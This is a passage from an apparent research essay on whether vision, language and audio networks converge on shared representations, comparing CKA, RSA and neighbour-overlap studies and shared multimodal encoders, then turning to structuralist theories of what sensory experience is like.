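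If the number of neighbours, *k*, is instead always one per cent of the items, the overlap stays about the same from a thousand items to millions. Vision and language models therefore place an item in the same broad region, but its closest neighbours within that region mostly differ between them.

This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because its main evidence uses 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about one per cent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in that evidence is coarse agreement about categories. The link with language ability also depends on this proportion, since with a million items it disappeared at *k* = 10 and returned when *k* was one per cent of the set.

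Neighbour overlap can also fall for a reason unrelated to the representations. Koepke and colleagues used a collection in which each caption has several computer-generated pictures, and added the pictures one at a time. The overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, yet CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. The overlap fell because a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures generated from the same caption, while the nearest captions still belonged to other scenes.

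Something similar could explain part of the fall with 15 million items, since many pictures on the web fit nearly the same description. To check whether poor captions caused the fall, the team had Google's Gemini model write descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. Overlap was higher with these captions, but it still fell as the set grew. The problem would be worse for sound, because one bark fits pictures of thousands of dogs.

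### Why CKA is high and RSA is low

Koepke and colleagues then used measures that do not depend on the size of the set. They paired photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with Gemini captions of various lengths. Their ceiling was the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling in calibrated CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent in RSA.

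The two measures weight the evidence differently. A network's representations vary along many independent directions, which can be ranked by variance. CKA can be written as a sum over these directions:

CKA = Σ λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ*(*uᵢ* · *vⱼ*)²

Here λ*ᵢ* is the variance along direction *i* in the image network and μ*ⱼ* the variance along direction *j* in the language network, each list scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The term *uᵢ* · *vⱼ* is the correlation between the items' positions along the two directions. Because the formula multiplies the variances, a few directions with high variance can dominate the result.

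Suppose each network has one direction with variance 10 and twenty with variance 1. If the networks match perfectly on the large direction and have nothing in common on the others, CKA is 100/120, or about 0.83, even though the twenty small directions contain two-thirds of each network's variance.

The version of RSA in this study compares only the order of the distances, so a pair of nearly equal distances counts as much as a pair that differs greatly. Directions with little variance often determine which of two nearly equal distances is larger. Disagreement along these directions therefore lowers RSA much more than CKA.

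To locate the agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, Koepke and colleagues kept only the largest few directions of each model and recomputed the scores on 5,000 photographs. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with three directions. As they added the rest, it fell to 0.55, while CKA changed by only 0.01. The three directions accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in one model and 31 per cent in the other, but 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. They repeated the test with 12 language models, once on single photographs and once on category averages, and RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases.

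Each modality has a consistent arrangement in the small directions that the other does not share. When the team compared two vision models in the same way, adding these directions lowered RSA by only 0.02, and for two language models by only 0.003. Noise would not match between separately trained models, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement between vision and language.

Vision and language models differ across categories as well as within them. Within single ImageNet categories, RSA between the modalities reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, compared with 51 to 58 per cent for all photographs together. For category averages, it was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Only about one pair of photographs in a thousand comes from the same category, so pairs from different categories largely determine the overall score. Much of the disagreement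 must therefore concern how individual photographs relate to photographs of other things. For example, a vision model may place a dog on a beach near a boat because of the sand and water, while a language model keeps them apart.

Three directions are also too few to explain neighbour overlap. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that, on Wikipedia pictures, compressing language representations to about 100 directions preserved most of the overlap with vision models, but much stronger compression destroyed it. The shared structure has far fewer dimensions than the thousands in a language model, but it includes more than a few broad contrasts.

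### Overlapping worlds

Koepke and colleagues interpret their results using a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. On this reading, vision and language models have overlapping Umwelten. They share broad categories but organise the details differently, and better training does not make them converge.

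Disagreement between networks of different modalities can have two causes. One input may lack information that the other contains, or both may contain it but the networks organise it differently. Koepke and colleagues attribute most of the gap to organisation, because agreement improved with longer captions only up to 100 to 250 words. They argue that if missing information were the obstacle, more description should have kept narrowing the gap.

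But longer captions may never supply the missing visual information. A thousand-word caption can list every object in a room and its colour without specifying the exact curve of a chair or the texture of a wall, and a vision model may rely on such properties. Captions from a single language model may also keep adding the same kinds of detail.

The ceiling is also too high for this purpose, because the two vision models receive the same photograph, down to accidents of lighting and framing, whereas the language model receives only a description of it. Giving the two vision models different photographs of the same scene would set a fairer ceiling. They would presumably agree less, which would leave a smaller gap for modality to explain. The experiments show a large and systematic difference between vision and language models, but not how much of it comes from organisation.

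### Better captions and the link with ability

The dispute over whether better models agree more also depends partly on captions. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 language models in one of the original comparisons and used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer ones with DINOv2. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the line still had some predictive value, but overlap seemed to have levelled off.

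These results all used the original Wikipedia captions, which are often short or barely describe the picture. Their poor quality reduces agreement even between language models. Two language models from different families had an RSA of 0.75 on the original captions, while language models given Gemini's captions had scores of 0.92 to 0.99.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* therefore compared several sets of captions. It measured the overlap of 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated this overlap with the language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

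| Captions | Correlation between overlap and MMLU score |
|---|---|
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia: short, noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The link with ability is strongest for the detailed captions and remains when a language model summarises them, so length alone does not explain it. The summaries still describe what is most noticeable in the picture. Calibration did not change the figure of 0.66. Overlap on DOCCI also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. Knowledge of what things are like, rather than skill at arithmetic, probably increases a language model's overlap with a vision model.

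These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 21 models. The 95 per cent interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.32 to 0.85, which includes the Wikipedia figure. The tests also used at most 1,024 items, usually with ten neighbours, so they measure the same coarse agreement as the earlier work. They support the view that better language models agree more with vision models about broad regions when the captions are good. They do not affect the finding that the models disagree about the closest items in a large set.

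### How close the scores come to the ceiling

The same paper provides comparisons for the original score of 0.16. Two vision models reached an overlap of up to 0.54 on the Wikipedia pictures, and two language models reached about 0.5, while a vision model and a language model reached 0.14. With the better captions of DOCCI and of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the best pairs of vision and language models exceeded 0.3, roughly 60 per cent of the overlap between two models of the same modality. The original score was therefore low in large part because of the captions, but a substantial gap remains with good ones.

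CLIP, which trains on pictures and captions together, had an overlap between the two of 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI, below the best pairs of separately trained models. CLIP learns to match each picture with its own caption, which evidently does not ensure that the two have the same neighbours. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer joint model, reached 0.41 and 0.45, so joint training can raise the overlap considerably.

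The training method complicates the comparison with a ceiling. The best separately trained pairs used language models built to represent whole passages. This fits the finding by Mashiah and colleagues that overlap depends on how stable a text encoder's representations are when the text is rephrased. They found the same pattern for images. Across 14 vision encoders, overlap with text correlated with low training loss on altered pictures (0.70 on COCO and 0.86 on Wikipedia pictures) and had a weak negative correlation with encoder size.

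Vision models often learn from altered copies of pictures, and most language models learn by predicting the next word. Two models of the same modality are therefore more likely to have similar training, so differences in training may explain some of the gap between modalities. They probably don't explain all of it, since a next-word model and a passage-embedding model still overlapped by about 0.5.

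### Shared and unique information

Averages over a thousand items also hide large differences among the items. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four vision models into a common space and measured how far apart the four representations of each picture were. Agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high on sets of pictures selected for having representations close together as on sets selected for having them far apart.

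The effect depends partly on the picture. Disagreement among three of the four vision models modestly predicted how far the fourth would deviate (correlations of 0.21 to 0.43). A score for "vision and language" therefore depends on the choice of pictures as well as on the models. Two of the vision models were versions of CLIP, so the consensus among all four already contained some influence from captions.

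Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested whether alignment depends on the information that two modalities share. They built artificial data from features shared by both modalities and features unique to each, then trained separate encoders to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of these features. As they replaced shared features with unique ones in the label, the highest alignment the encoders could reach, measured by CKA, fell.

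The experiment also separates an input's content from its form. The team passed the data for one modality through a network that changed their form without losing information. When the label depended mainly on shared features, a deeper encoder could largely undo the change, and its representations became more like those of the other encoder. When the label depended mainly on unique features, extra depth did not reliably increase the similarity. A capable network may therefore be able to overcome a difference in form, such as that between a photograph and a spectrogram, while a difference in content limits how similar the representations can become, whatever the network's size.

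This fits the weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis. But both encoders trained on the same labels, and the labels determined which features mattered. When an encoder trains without labels, something else has to determine which features it represents.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found a similar decline with real vision and language models when they deleted characters from captions and replaced pixels with noise. This test isolates the effect of unique information less well, because deleting letters also removes information that the picture and caption shared and gives the language model misspelled text unlike most of its training data. The decline shows that damaging the inputs reduces agreement, but it doesn't establish that unique information prevents agreement.

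### Tests with video and sound

Results for video are much like those for still images. Gröger and colleagues compared video models with language models on 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA did not increase with model ability. Neighbour overlap did, but only for the two larger video models, so a weak encoder in one modality may hide a trend in the other.

Koepke and colleagues ran their set-size test on captioned video and captioned sound, with up to 100,000 clips of each. Overlap with a language model fell as the set grew when the number of neighbours, *k*, was fixed, but stayed stable when *k* was one per cent of the set. Both results match those for pictures. But better language models had only slightly more overlap with the video model, and no more with the audio model.

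Koepke and colleagues suggest that the result for sound is flat because the audio captions are terse. A caption such as "a dog barks" omits the dog's size, the room's echo and the rhythm of the barking, so a stronger language model has no extra detail to use. The improvement with DOCCI captions makes this explanation plausible, but the flat result could also mean that hearing has less in common with language than sight has.

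The results of Mashiah and colleagues suggest that agreement with sound may instead depend on a language model's stability under rephrasing, which a ranking by skill at predicting text might miss. Detailed captions for the same recordings would help to decide between the two explanations. If the trend appeared with them, it was missing before because the original captions were too short.

All of these tests compare sound with images indirectly, through captions. An audio model's and a vision model's representations could each match those of captions about dogs and trains but have nothing else in common. Or the two models could also have similar representations of an object's weight or speed, which captions seldom mention.

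Tjandrasuwita and colleagues directly compared networks trained on images with networks trained on sound. They trained separate encoders of various depths and correlated the agreement between the image and sound encoders with each encoder's performance on its task.

| Data and task | Correlation with image encoder's performance | Correlation with sound encoder's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Written and spoken digits: name the digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |
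| Videos: detect sarcasm | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Videos: judge sentiment | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Videos: recognise emotion | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Videos: detect humour | −0.38 | −0.37 |

Encoders that performed better on digits also agreed more with each other, but on the other tasks the relation was weak or negative. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues attribute this difference to how much information the modalities share. An image of a 7 and a recording of "seven" both identify the digit, while a joke may depend on a facial expression that can't be heard.

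The digit correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 are less impressive than they look. A written 7 and a spoken "seven" share only the digit, and both encoders learned the same ten labels. Those labels alone could produce much of the agreement, as with the colour networks of Laakso and Cottrell. The correlations also measure only whether agreement and performance rise together, not how much the image and sound encoders agree or how close that comes to the agreement between two encoders for the same sense.

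### An experiment for two senses

A convincing test would have to separate the effect of the sense from the effects of labels, captions, training methods and missing information. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record events that can be both seen and heard, such as objects of different sizes and materials falling onto different surfaces. Use two cameras and two microphones for each event, and vary the location independently of the object, so that neither background nor echo gives the object away.
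2. Train image encoders on pictures alone and sound encoders on recordings alone, from random starting weights and without labels, captions or paired clips. Use the same architecture and training method for both senses, then repeat the whole comparison with other methods and several sizes of network.
3. Measure agreement between image and sound encoders on new events. Report calibrated RSA and neighbour overlap, with *k* both fixed and proportional to the number of events, as the set grows from a thousand events to a million.
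4. Set the ceiling with two image encoders that receive views from different cameras, and with two sound encoders that receive recordings from different microphones. Each encoder then has its own record of the event, as it does in the comparison between senses.
5. Repeat the test in a simulation in which size, material and speed fully determine both the picture and the sound, and in which either one is enough to recover all three. Then add properties that only one sense reveals, such as colour, and measure how much agreement is lost.

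If agreement between the senses approached the ceiling at every *k* as the networks grew, the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis would be right for these two senses. If agreement approached the ceiling in the simulation but fell short once one sense carried information the other lacked, the difference would come from the information each sense provides. The strongest evidence that the sense itself affects the representation would be a gap that persisted in the simulation across training methods and network sizes, because the picture and the sound there contain exactly the same facts.

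Training on altered copies needs particular care, because cropping a picture and cutting a recording discard different information. In the simulation, engineers could avoid this mismatch by altering the event instead of the picture or recording. They could make the object slightly heavier or faster, then generate a new picture and a new sound for the separate encoders to learn from.

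## Can one network serve two senses?

Most of the networks compared so far differ in training method as well as input. Imam and colleagues used the same design for every sense in their fully connected controls, but each network had its own weights. A stricter test is to make one set of weights process two senses, much as neuroscientists have done with rewired animal brains. If sight and hearing need the same processing, a shared network should do about as well as two separate ones.

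To tell whether one network serves two senses, researchers need to check its accuracy and also whether a bark and a picture of a dog produce similar representations inside it. Accuracy alone is not enough because a network with spare capacity could use some units for pictures and the rest for sounds, effectively working as two separate networks.

### Shared layers for sound and video

*UAVM* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a model built from transformer layers, in which each position in a sequence draws information from the others, in proportions computed from the input. The model turns a ten-second clip into 30 vectors for the sound and 30 for the video. Each set goes through three layers of its own, then through three shared layers and a shared classifier that assigns one of VGGSound's 309 event labels.

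Each training step uses either sound or video, so the model never learns which soundtrack belongs to which video. It classified 56.5 per cent of clips correctly by sound and 49.9 per cent by video. A version with no shared layers reached 56.5 and 49.7 per cent, so sharing layers did not reduce accuracy, and it cut the number of weights by about a quarter.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the shared layers used a common representation by training a simple classifier to tell from a representation whether the input was sound or video. The classifier made no errors on the separate layers, but its accuracy dropped suddenly at the first shared layer. When the shared layers had few dimensions, it could not tell sound from video at the last layer. As the team increased the dimensions from 16 to 1,024, the two gradually became distinguishable.

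The team also tried to match the sound from each of about 1,500 clips to its own video by comparing vectors. With separate networks, this almost never worked in layers before the final class scores. In UAVM it worked in earlier layers, and the more layers the model shared, the earlier it worked. With 128 dimensions, UAVM was about 20 per cent better at retrieval than separate networks, although both classified about equally well.

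The separate networks could fail at this search even if their geometries matched, because the search compares vectors unit by unit and the units of separately trained networks don't correspond. Sharing layers gives sound and video common coordinates, but the experiment does not test whether it also makes the distances among sounds more like the distances among videos.

Above 128 dimensions, retrieval became worse while classification kept improving, likely because the classifier depends only on a total. Suppose it scores "dog barking" by adding the activations of two units. A sound with activations (1, 0) and a video with activations (0, 1) both score 1, but their vectors are at right angles, which makes it harder to retrieve one from the other. Sound and video have to share directions when there are too few dimensions to give each its own for all 309 classes, but they can separate when there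 are more. Extra capacity therefore does not by itself bring two modalities together, even inside one network.

The attention maps also show that shared weights can process the two inputs differently. Even with 16 dimensions, the last layer attended most to different moments in the sound and the video of the same clip. The two maps were more similar in versions with more separate layers before the shared ones. Gong and colleagues infer that the separate layers learn to align the informative moments in time, so the shared layers can process the two inputs more similarly.

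UAVM's shared layers receive features from two frozen networks, not raw sound or pixels, and both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. The shared labels also make the representations of sounds and videos of the same event more similar, as they did in Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. The experiment shows that one set of upper layers can classify prepared features from both senses, but it doesn't show that one network can learn both from the start.

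### A shared encoder trained from scratch

Teotia, Bardes and colleagues (2026), in *MJEPA*, removed the labels and the image-trained start. They trained encoders of about 300 million parameters on some 1.8 million AudioSet clips. The program hides parts of a clip, and the network predicts the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The loss is the average over hidden parts *i* of

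‖*P*(*E*(*x*))*ᵢ* − *Ē*(*y*)*ᵢ*‖₁

Here *x* is the visible part of the clip, *y* is the whole clip, *E* is the encoder, *P* makes the prediction, and *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

After training, the team froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its representations to label sound events. They measured performance by mean average precision. For each label, the classifier ranked all the test clips. At each clip that had the label, the team computed the share of correct clips up to and including that one, then averaged these shares. If only the first and fourth clips are correct, the shares are 1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The figures below are the mean over all labels, multiplied by 100.

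| Encoder | Sound | Video | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate encoders | 30.87 | 19.84 | – |
| One shared encoder | 28.70 | 17.90 | 32.38 |
| Shared, with prediction between sound and video | 33.52 | 19.58 | 36.34 |
| The same, also trained on sound and video as one input | 38.89 | 25.38 | 42.90 |

On its own, sharing an encoder made performance worse for both senses, and Teotia and colleagues cite three earlier audio-visual systems with the same problem. They attribute this to training on the two senses, which pushes the weights in different directions. But the shared encoder kept about 93 per cent of the score for sound and 90 per cent for video, so the two kinds of processing are largely compatible.

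Some of the drop in performance, perhaps all of it, could come from competition for capacity rather than from the difference between the senses, because one shared encoder has half as many weights as two separate encoders of the same size. Training one encoder on two unrelated collections of silent video would show how much sharing reduces performance within a single sense. The drop for sound and video would be evidence that they need different processing only if it were larger than the drop for the two video collections.

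The alignment objective in the third row makes the network predict an overall representation of the video from the sound, and vice versa. It applies only to the last layer, because the team expected early layers to hold details specific to one sense, such as textures or frequency patterns. With this objective, performance on sound exceeded its separate baseline, while performance on video remained slightly below its own. Video performance exceeded its baseline only when the encoder also received both inputs together.

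These gains may come from the alignment objective rather than from sharing weights. The objective uses the pairing of sound with video, which the separate encoders never had. For example, the network can learn from sound that two different-looking scenes both contain a dog. Separate encoders trained with the same objective might have gained just as much, but the published experiments do not include them.

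### What alignment adds and removes

Alignment can connect modalities that never occur together in training. Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2017), in *See, Hear, and Read*, trained a network with shared upper layers on images paired with sounds and images paired with sentences. When sentences were used as queries in a search among 1,000 items, the matching sound had a median rank of 135, compared with 500 by chance. Some units responded to the same concept in all three modalities. But the training rewarded agreement between pairs and used an image classifier's categories as targets for sounds and text too. The result therefore shows that a network can learn common units when agreement is rewarded, but not that such units would arise without that reward.

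Alignment may also remove what is specific to a sense. Vosoughi, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Sound Replace Vision in LLaVA With Token Substitution?*, write the information in a sound representation *A* as

*H*(*A*) = *I*(*A*; *V*) + *H*(*A* | *V*)

The first term on the right is what it shares with the visual representation *V*, and the second is what vision does not reveal. The team trained a small network to map sound representations into the space of the image model CLIP. For one encoder, the share of sounds for which the right image ranked first rose from 0.8 to 45.2 per cent on one collection. But the descriptions that a vision-language model generated from the mapped representations became poorer.

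Such a mapping can lose information specific to sound, but Vosoughi and colleagues overstate this when they call the loss inevitable, since a reversible mapping loses nothing. MJEPA also became better at recognising sounds after alignment, probably because it still had to predict the hidden parts of each sound from the rest. The risk of losing information is greatest when a network is trained only to match images.

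### When unpaired data helps

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, found that sharing weights without paired data improved performance, the opposite of the result in MJEPA's second row. Their method sends representations from different modalities through a shared network, one modality at a time. With one labelled recording per class, adding unpaired images raised accuracy on sounds from 28.8 to 34.6 per cent on a 19-class set and from 25.7 to 37.2 per cent on a 27-class set. Sounds also helped classify images. With four recordings per class, however, adding images lowered accuracy on the 19-class set from 52.2 to 50.0 per cent.

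The theory behind the method treats each modality as a noisy measurement of common quantities. If pictures alone estimate a quantity with variance *v*₁ and sounds alone with variance *v*₂, the variance *v* of the combined estimate satisfies

1/*v* = 1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂

Two estimates with variance 0.1 combine into one with variance 0.05, even if no picture shows the same event as any recording. But the proof assumes that the learner already knows how each input depends on the common quantities. A network has to learn this, and MJEPA's loss may be partly due to the difficulty of learning it for two senses at once.

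A control with unrelated text suggests that shared content matters. With one labelled photograph of each type of scene, adding descriptions of scenes raised accuracy from 34.2 to 41.8 per cent, while adding descriptions of cars raised it to 35.3 per cent. The 41.8 per cent figure overstates the difference, because that classifier started from the average text representation of each scene. Without that starting point, it reached 37.3 per cent.

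The two studies are compatible. Gupta and colleagues shared a small network on top of existing encoders and mostly had very few labelled examples, so even weak information from another modality helped. Their audio encoder, AudioCLIP, had already been trained on sounds paired with images and text. Their method also improved image representations without labels, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points on eight datasets, but it still started from features extracted by other networks. MJEPA was trained from scratch, with far more data for each sense.

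### Reusing weights from another modality

Engineers can also train a network on one modality and then continue training it on another. If the two need similar processing, the earlier training should help. *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification* (Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao, 2020) found that networks first trained on ImageNet learned to classify spectrograms better than the same networks starting from random weights.

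*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) measured how much a transformer that divides a spectrogram into square patches gains from starting with image-trained weights. With about 22,000 AudioSet training clips, those weights raised mean average precision from 14.8 to 34.7. With about two million clips, they raised it from 36.6 to 45.9. Image training therefore partly makes up for a shortage of sound data, and it helps less when more sound data is available. MJEPA, which never trained on ImageNet, scored 38.9 on sound with a frozen encoder. The best earlier audio-visual model scored 34.3 on the same test; it had started from ImageNet weights but was also smaller.

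Two controls in *AST* show what carries over from images to sound. An image transformer learns a vector for each patch's position. Replacing these vectors with random ones lowered the score on the smaller set from 34.7 to 30.5, still about twice the score from a fully random start, so knowledge of how patches are arranged explains only part of the gain. In the other control, with random starting weights, narrow strips covering all frequencies scored slightly higher than squares of the same area (15.4 against 14.3). This is consistent with a voice's harmonics being spread across the frequency axis. *AST* still used squares because no image-trained weights existed for strips.

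Neither control separates the effect of images from that of extra training in general. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues came closer in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021), where they froze the main layers of the language model GPT-2 and trained less than 0.1 per cent of its parameters on images, calculations and proteins. On small photographs, GPT-2 reached 68.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 for frozen random weights, 62.6 for a network first trained to memorise strings of bits and 72.5 for one first trained on images. On proteins, GPT-2 scored 12.7 per cent, random weights 9.3 and the image network 7.5. The type of data a network is first trained on evidently matters, and training first on images can be worse than no earlier training when the new data are very different.

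Lu and colleagues also reported that the frozen language model matched transformers trained in full on the new task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced this result to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. For nearly every task, the original experiments used the same rate, just below the point where full training breaks down. The accuracies below are for each network at its best rate.

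| Network | List calculations | Handwritten digits | Photographs in patches | Grey photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, language-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, language start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Language training helps a frozen network on every task, but its layers don't work as well as layers trained on the new input. When the whole network can adapt, starting from language training makes a large difference only for photographs read one pixel at a time. This may be because the network has to relate distant items in a sequence of 1,024, and training on text gives it practice in relating distant words. That explanation assumes less than shared knowledge of what objects are like. Gupta and colleagues later found that weights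 from the language model BERT also gave an image transformer a better start than random weights, but either explanation could account for this result.

### One encoder for pictures, video and sound

The latest shared encoder matches many specialised ones. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a single transformer on images, video, sound, and video with sound. It classified 83.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 84.1 per cent for an image-only model of the same family. Given a caption from AudioCaps, it ranked the right recording first 42.2 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for the best specialised audio model. The team rescaled the similarity scores for audio alone, so this small lead is weak evidence that the shared model is better at the task.

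The encoder started from weights trained on captioned images, and in every modality it learned to match inputs with text. Sound also has its own input layer, which keeps all the frequencies at each moment together. Sun and colleagues state that joint training improves performance in each modality over separate training. But they compare the encoder with other teams' models, not with separate encoders trained on the same data. One network can clearly serve both senses well, given a suitable input layer and a common target, but it is unknown whether sharing the network improves its performance.

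### What a clean comparison must hold fixed

A difference between a sound network and an image network is good evidence about the senses only if five other things are equal:

- The architecture, including the number of weights available to each sense.
- The training objective. MJEPA uses the same formula for both senses, but it hides random patches of sound and large blocks of video, which may make one prediction harder.
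- The amount of data, including earlier training. UAVM's sound features came from a network trained on labelled sounds, and its video features from one trained only on photographs. This may be why UAVM did better by sound on VGGSound, where the models tested by Jiang and colleagues did better by sight.
- The task. AudioSet's labels name sounds, so MJEPA's higher score for sound doesn't mean that it learned less from video.
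- The information in the input.

The studies control these factors to different degrees, and most of them compare two ways of training rather than two senses.

| Study | What it compares | Held fixed | Also differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, UAVM | Shared and separate upper layers | Clips, labels, objective, depth | Number of weights |
| Teotia and colleagues | Shared and separate encoders | Clips, objective, encoder design | Number of weights |
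| Teotia and colleagues | Sharing with and without alignment | Clips, encoder design | Objective, use of pairs |
| Gupta and colleagues | Training with and without another modality | Target examples, task | Total data |
| Gong and colleagues, AST | Image-trained and random start | Architecture, sound clips, task | Total data |
| Rothermel and colleagues | Language-trained and random start | Architecture, task, tuning procedure | Total data |
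| Sun and colleagues | One encoder and other teams' specialised models | Test sets | Architecture, objective, data |

None of these studies equalises the information that sound and pictures carry. UAVM's tests on VGGSound come closest, because the clips in that dataset always show the source of the sound, but a picture of a trumpet doesn't show which note it is playing.

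## The case that structure fixes what an experience is like

Seeing a trumpet and hearing its note are two very different experiences of one event. Structuralism about experience holds that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it resembles and differs from other experiences. This is the premise needed to connect differences between experiences with differences between representations. If it is true, a table of distances between representations is the right kind of data for explaining why seeing and hearing feel different.

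### Building a quality space

A quality space orders the qualities that a sense presents so that more similar qualities are closer together. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, explains how to derive this order from simple judgements. A person may judge that colour sample *x* matches *y* and that *y* matches *z*, but see a difference between *x* and *z*. The quality of *y* must then lie between the other two. Researchers can also ask which of two samples looks more like a third, then look for the fewest dimensions in which the distances between samples agree with the answers.

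Three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness) are enough to describe coloured patches under controlled lighting, but other stimuli need more. Brown is missing from this space because a colour looks brown only against brighter surroundings. Gloss, shadow and transparency add further dimensions. A quality space therefore depends on the choice of stimuli, as a similarity score between two networks does.

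The space orders qualities rather than stimuli. Orange lies between red and yellow, but two lights that both look orange can be different mixtures of wavelengths. People also differ in which stimuli look which color to them. When researchers ask for a green with no trace of yellow or blue, each person is consistent in which color chip they pick, but different people pick different chips, and one person's choice may look bluish to another. They share only the pattern of relations, in which pure green lies between the yellowish greens and the bluish ones, whichever chip looks pure green to them.

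Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds the space of qualities from just noticeable differences rather than judgments of similarity, because he thinks people judge their own experiences unreliably. A just noticeable difference is the smallest physical change that a person detects on a set share of trials, sometimes half. The researcher starts from one stimulus and moves outward in these steps until a further change makes the stimulus imperceptible, which marks the edge of the space. The distance between two qualities is the number of steps between them.

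People can discriminate some stimuli without being aware of them, so Rosenthal's space covers mental qualities whether or not they are conscious. A researcher could measure the same steps for a neural network, but the measurements would only show what the network can tell apart, not whether it experiences anything.

Both methods idealise. *Modeling Mental Qualities* (Lee 2021) represents qualities as regions rather than points, so it can represent imprecise experiences. For example, a colour seen at the edge of the visual field would take up a larger region than the same colour seen at the centre.

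### Hue as a circle, pitch as a line or helix

Small steps in hue lead from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, forming a circle. The circle arises in the eye and brain, since wavelengths run in a line from short to long. Pitch forms a line, because small steps up continue until the sound is too high to hear and never lead back to the first note.

Similarity judgements complicate the line, because notes an octave apart sound closely related. A helix can represent this. Pitch climbs along it, and each full turn is an octave, so every C lies directly above the one before. If the helix has a radius of 1 and rises by 1 per octave, two notes Δ octaves apart are at a distance of

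*d* = √(4 sin²(πΔ) + Δ²)

C sharp is then 0.52 from middle C, the next C up is 1 away, and the F sharp halfway between the two Cs is 2.06 away. Counting just noticeable differences would put the higher C farther away than F sharp, because the count passes F sharp on the way. So the shape of a quality space depends partly on how it is built.

### Why structure might be enough

Clark argues that only relations of similarity can define a quality such as orange. The definition cannot refer to ripe oranges or any other stimulus, because any stimulus might have looked different, or to the effects of seeing orange, because none is unique to it. Orange can be defined only as a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise. Red, yellow and turquoise need definitions of the same kind, so together the definitions describe a single web of relations.

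Clark concludes that the character of an experience is relational, even though the color orange seems to have a nature of its own. He compares it to the weight of a bag of groceries, which seems to belong to the bag alone but would decrease if someone removed the Earth's core.

Paul Boghossian and David Velleman object that a person does not see that there are yellower and bluer shades just by seeing a red patch. Clark replies that a shade can have a place in the order without appearing to have it. The patch looks red because of where the person's sensory state lies among other possible states, but the person does not see that location.

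This answers the objection, but the argument from definition still does not establish structuralism. Relations might single out orange without making it what it is, just as an address can single out a house without making it what it is. Clark offers his view as an empirical hypothesis rather than an analysis of ordinary concepts, so its support has to come from how well it explains what is known about the senses.

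### The argument in four steps

A structuralist can argue from the geometry of neural activity to the difference between two senses as follows:

1. Relational structure fixes the character of an experience. This step needs structuralism itself. The existence of quality spaces is not enough, because the similarities might merely follow from characters that experiences have independently. The structure must also be irregular enough to pin each quality down, since a perfectly symmetrical space could be turned round without changing any distance.
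2. Neural geometry carries that structure. Distances between patterns of activity must follow distances in the quality space, and they must do so in whatever part of the brain is responsible for the experience. For an artificial network, this step also needs some reason to think that the network has experiences.
3. The geometries of two senses differ. Showing this requires measurements of the qualities themselves, such as hues and pitches. It also requires a method that works without pairs, because no pitch corresponds to red.
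4. The difference in geometry explains the difference in character. This needs evidence that the difference is of the right kind, since geometries also differ within a sense, for example between hue and visual position.

If structure fixes what an experience is like, two experiences with the same structure must feel the same, but two with different structures might also feel the same, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 have the same total. So even if an image network and a sound network were both conscious and had different geometries, their experiences might still feel the same. The argument works better for people, because we already know that seeing and hearing feel different and only need to explain why.

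Structuralists would face a more serious problem if sight and hearing had exactly the same structure, because their view would then imply that the two feel the same, and they don't. The partial agreement found between networks does not create this problem, because it mostly concerns scenes and objects. An image network and a sound network could represent dogs and trains with the same structure even if hues formed a circle in the image network and pitches formed a line in the sound network.

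### Evidence from the brain

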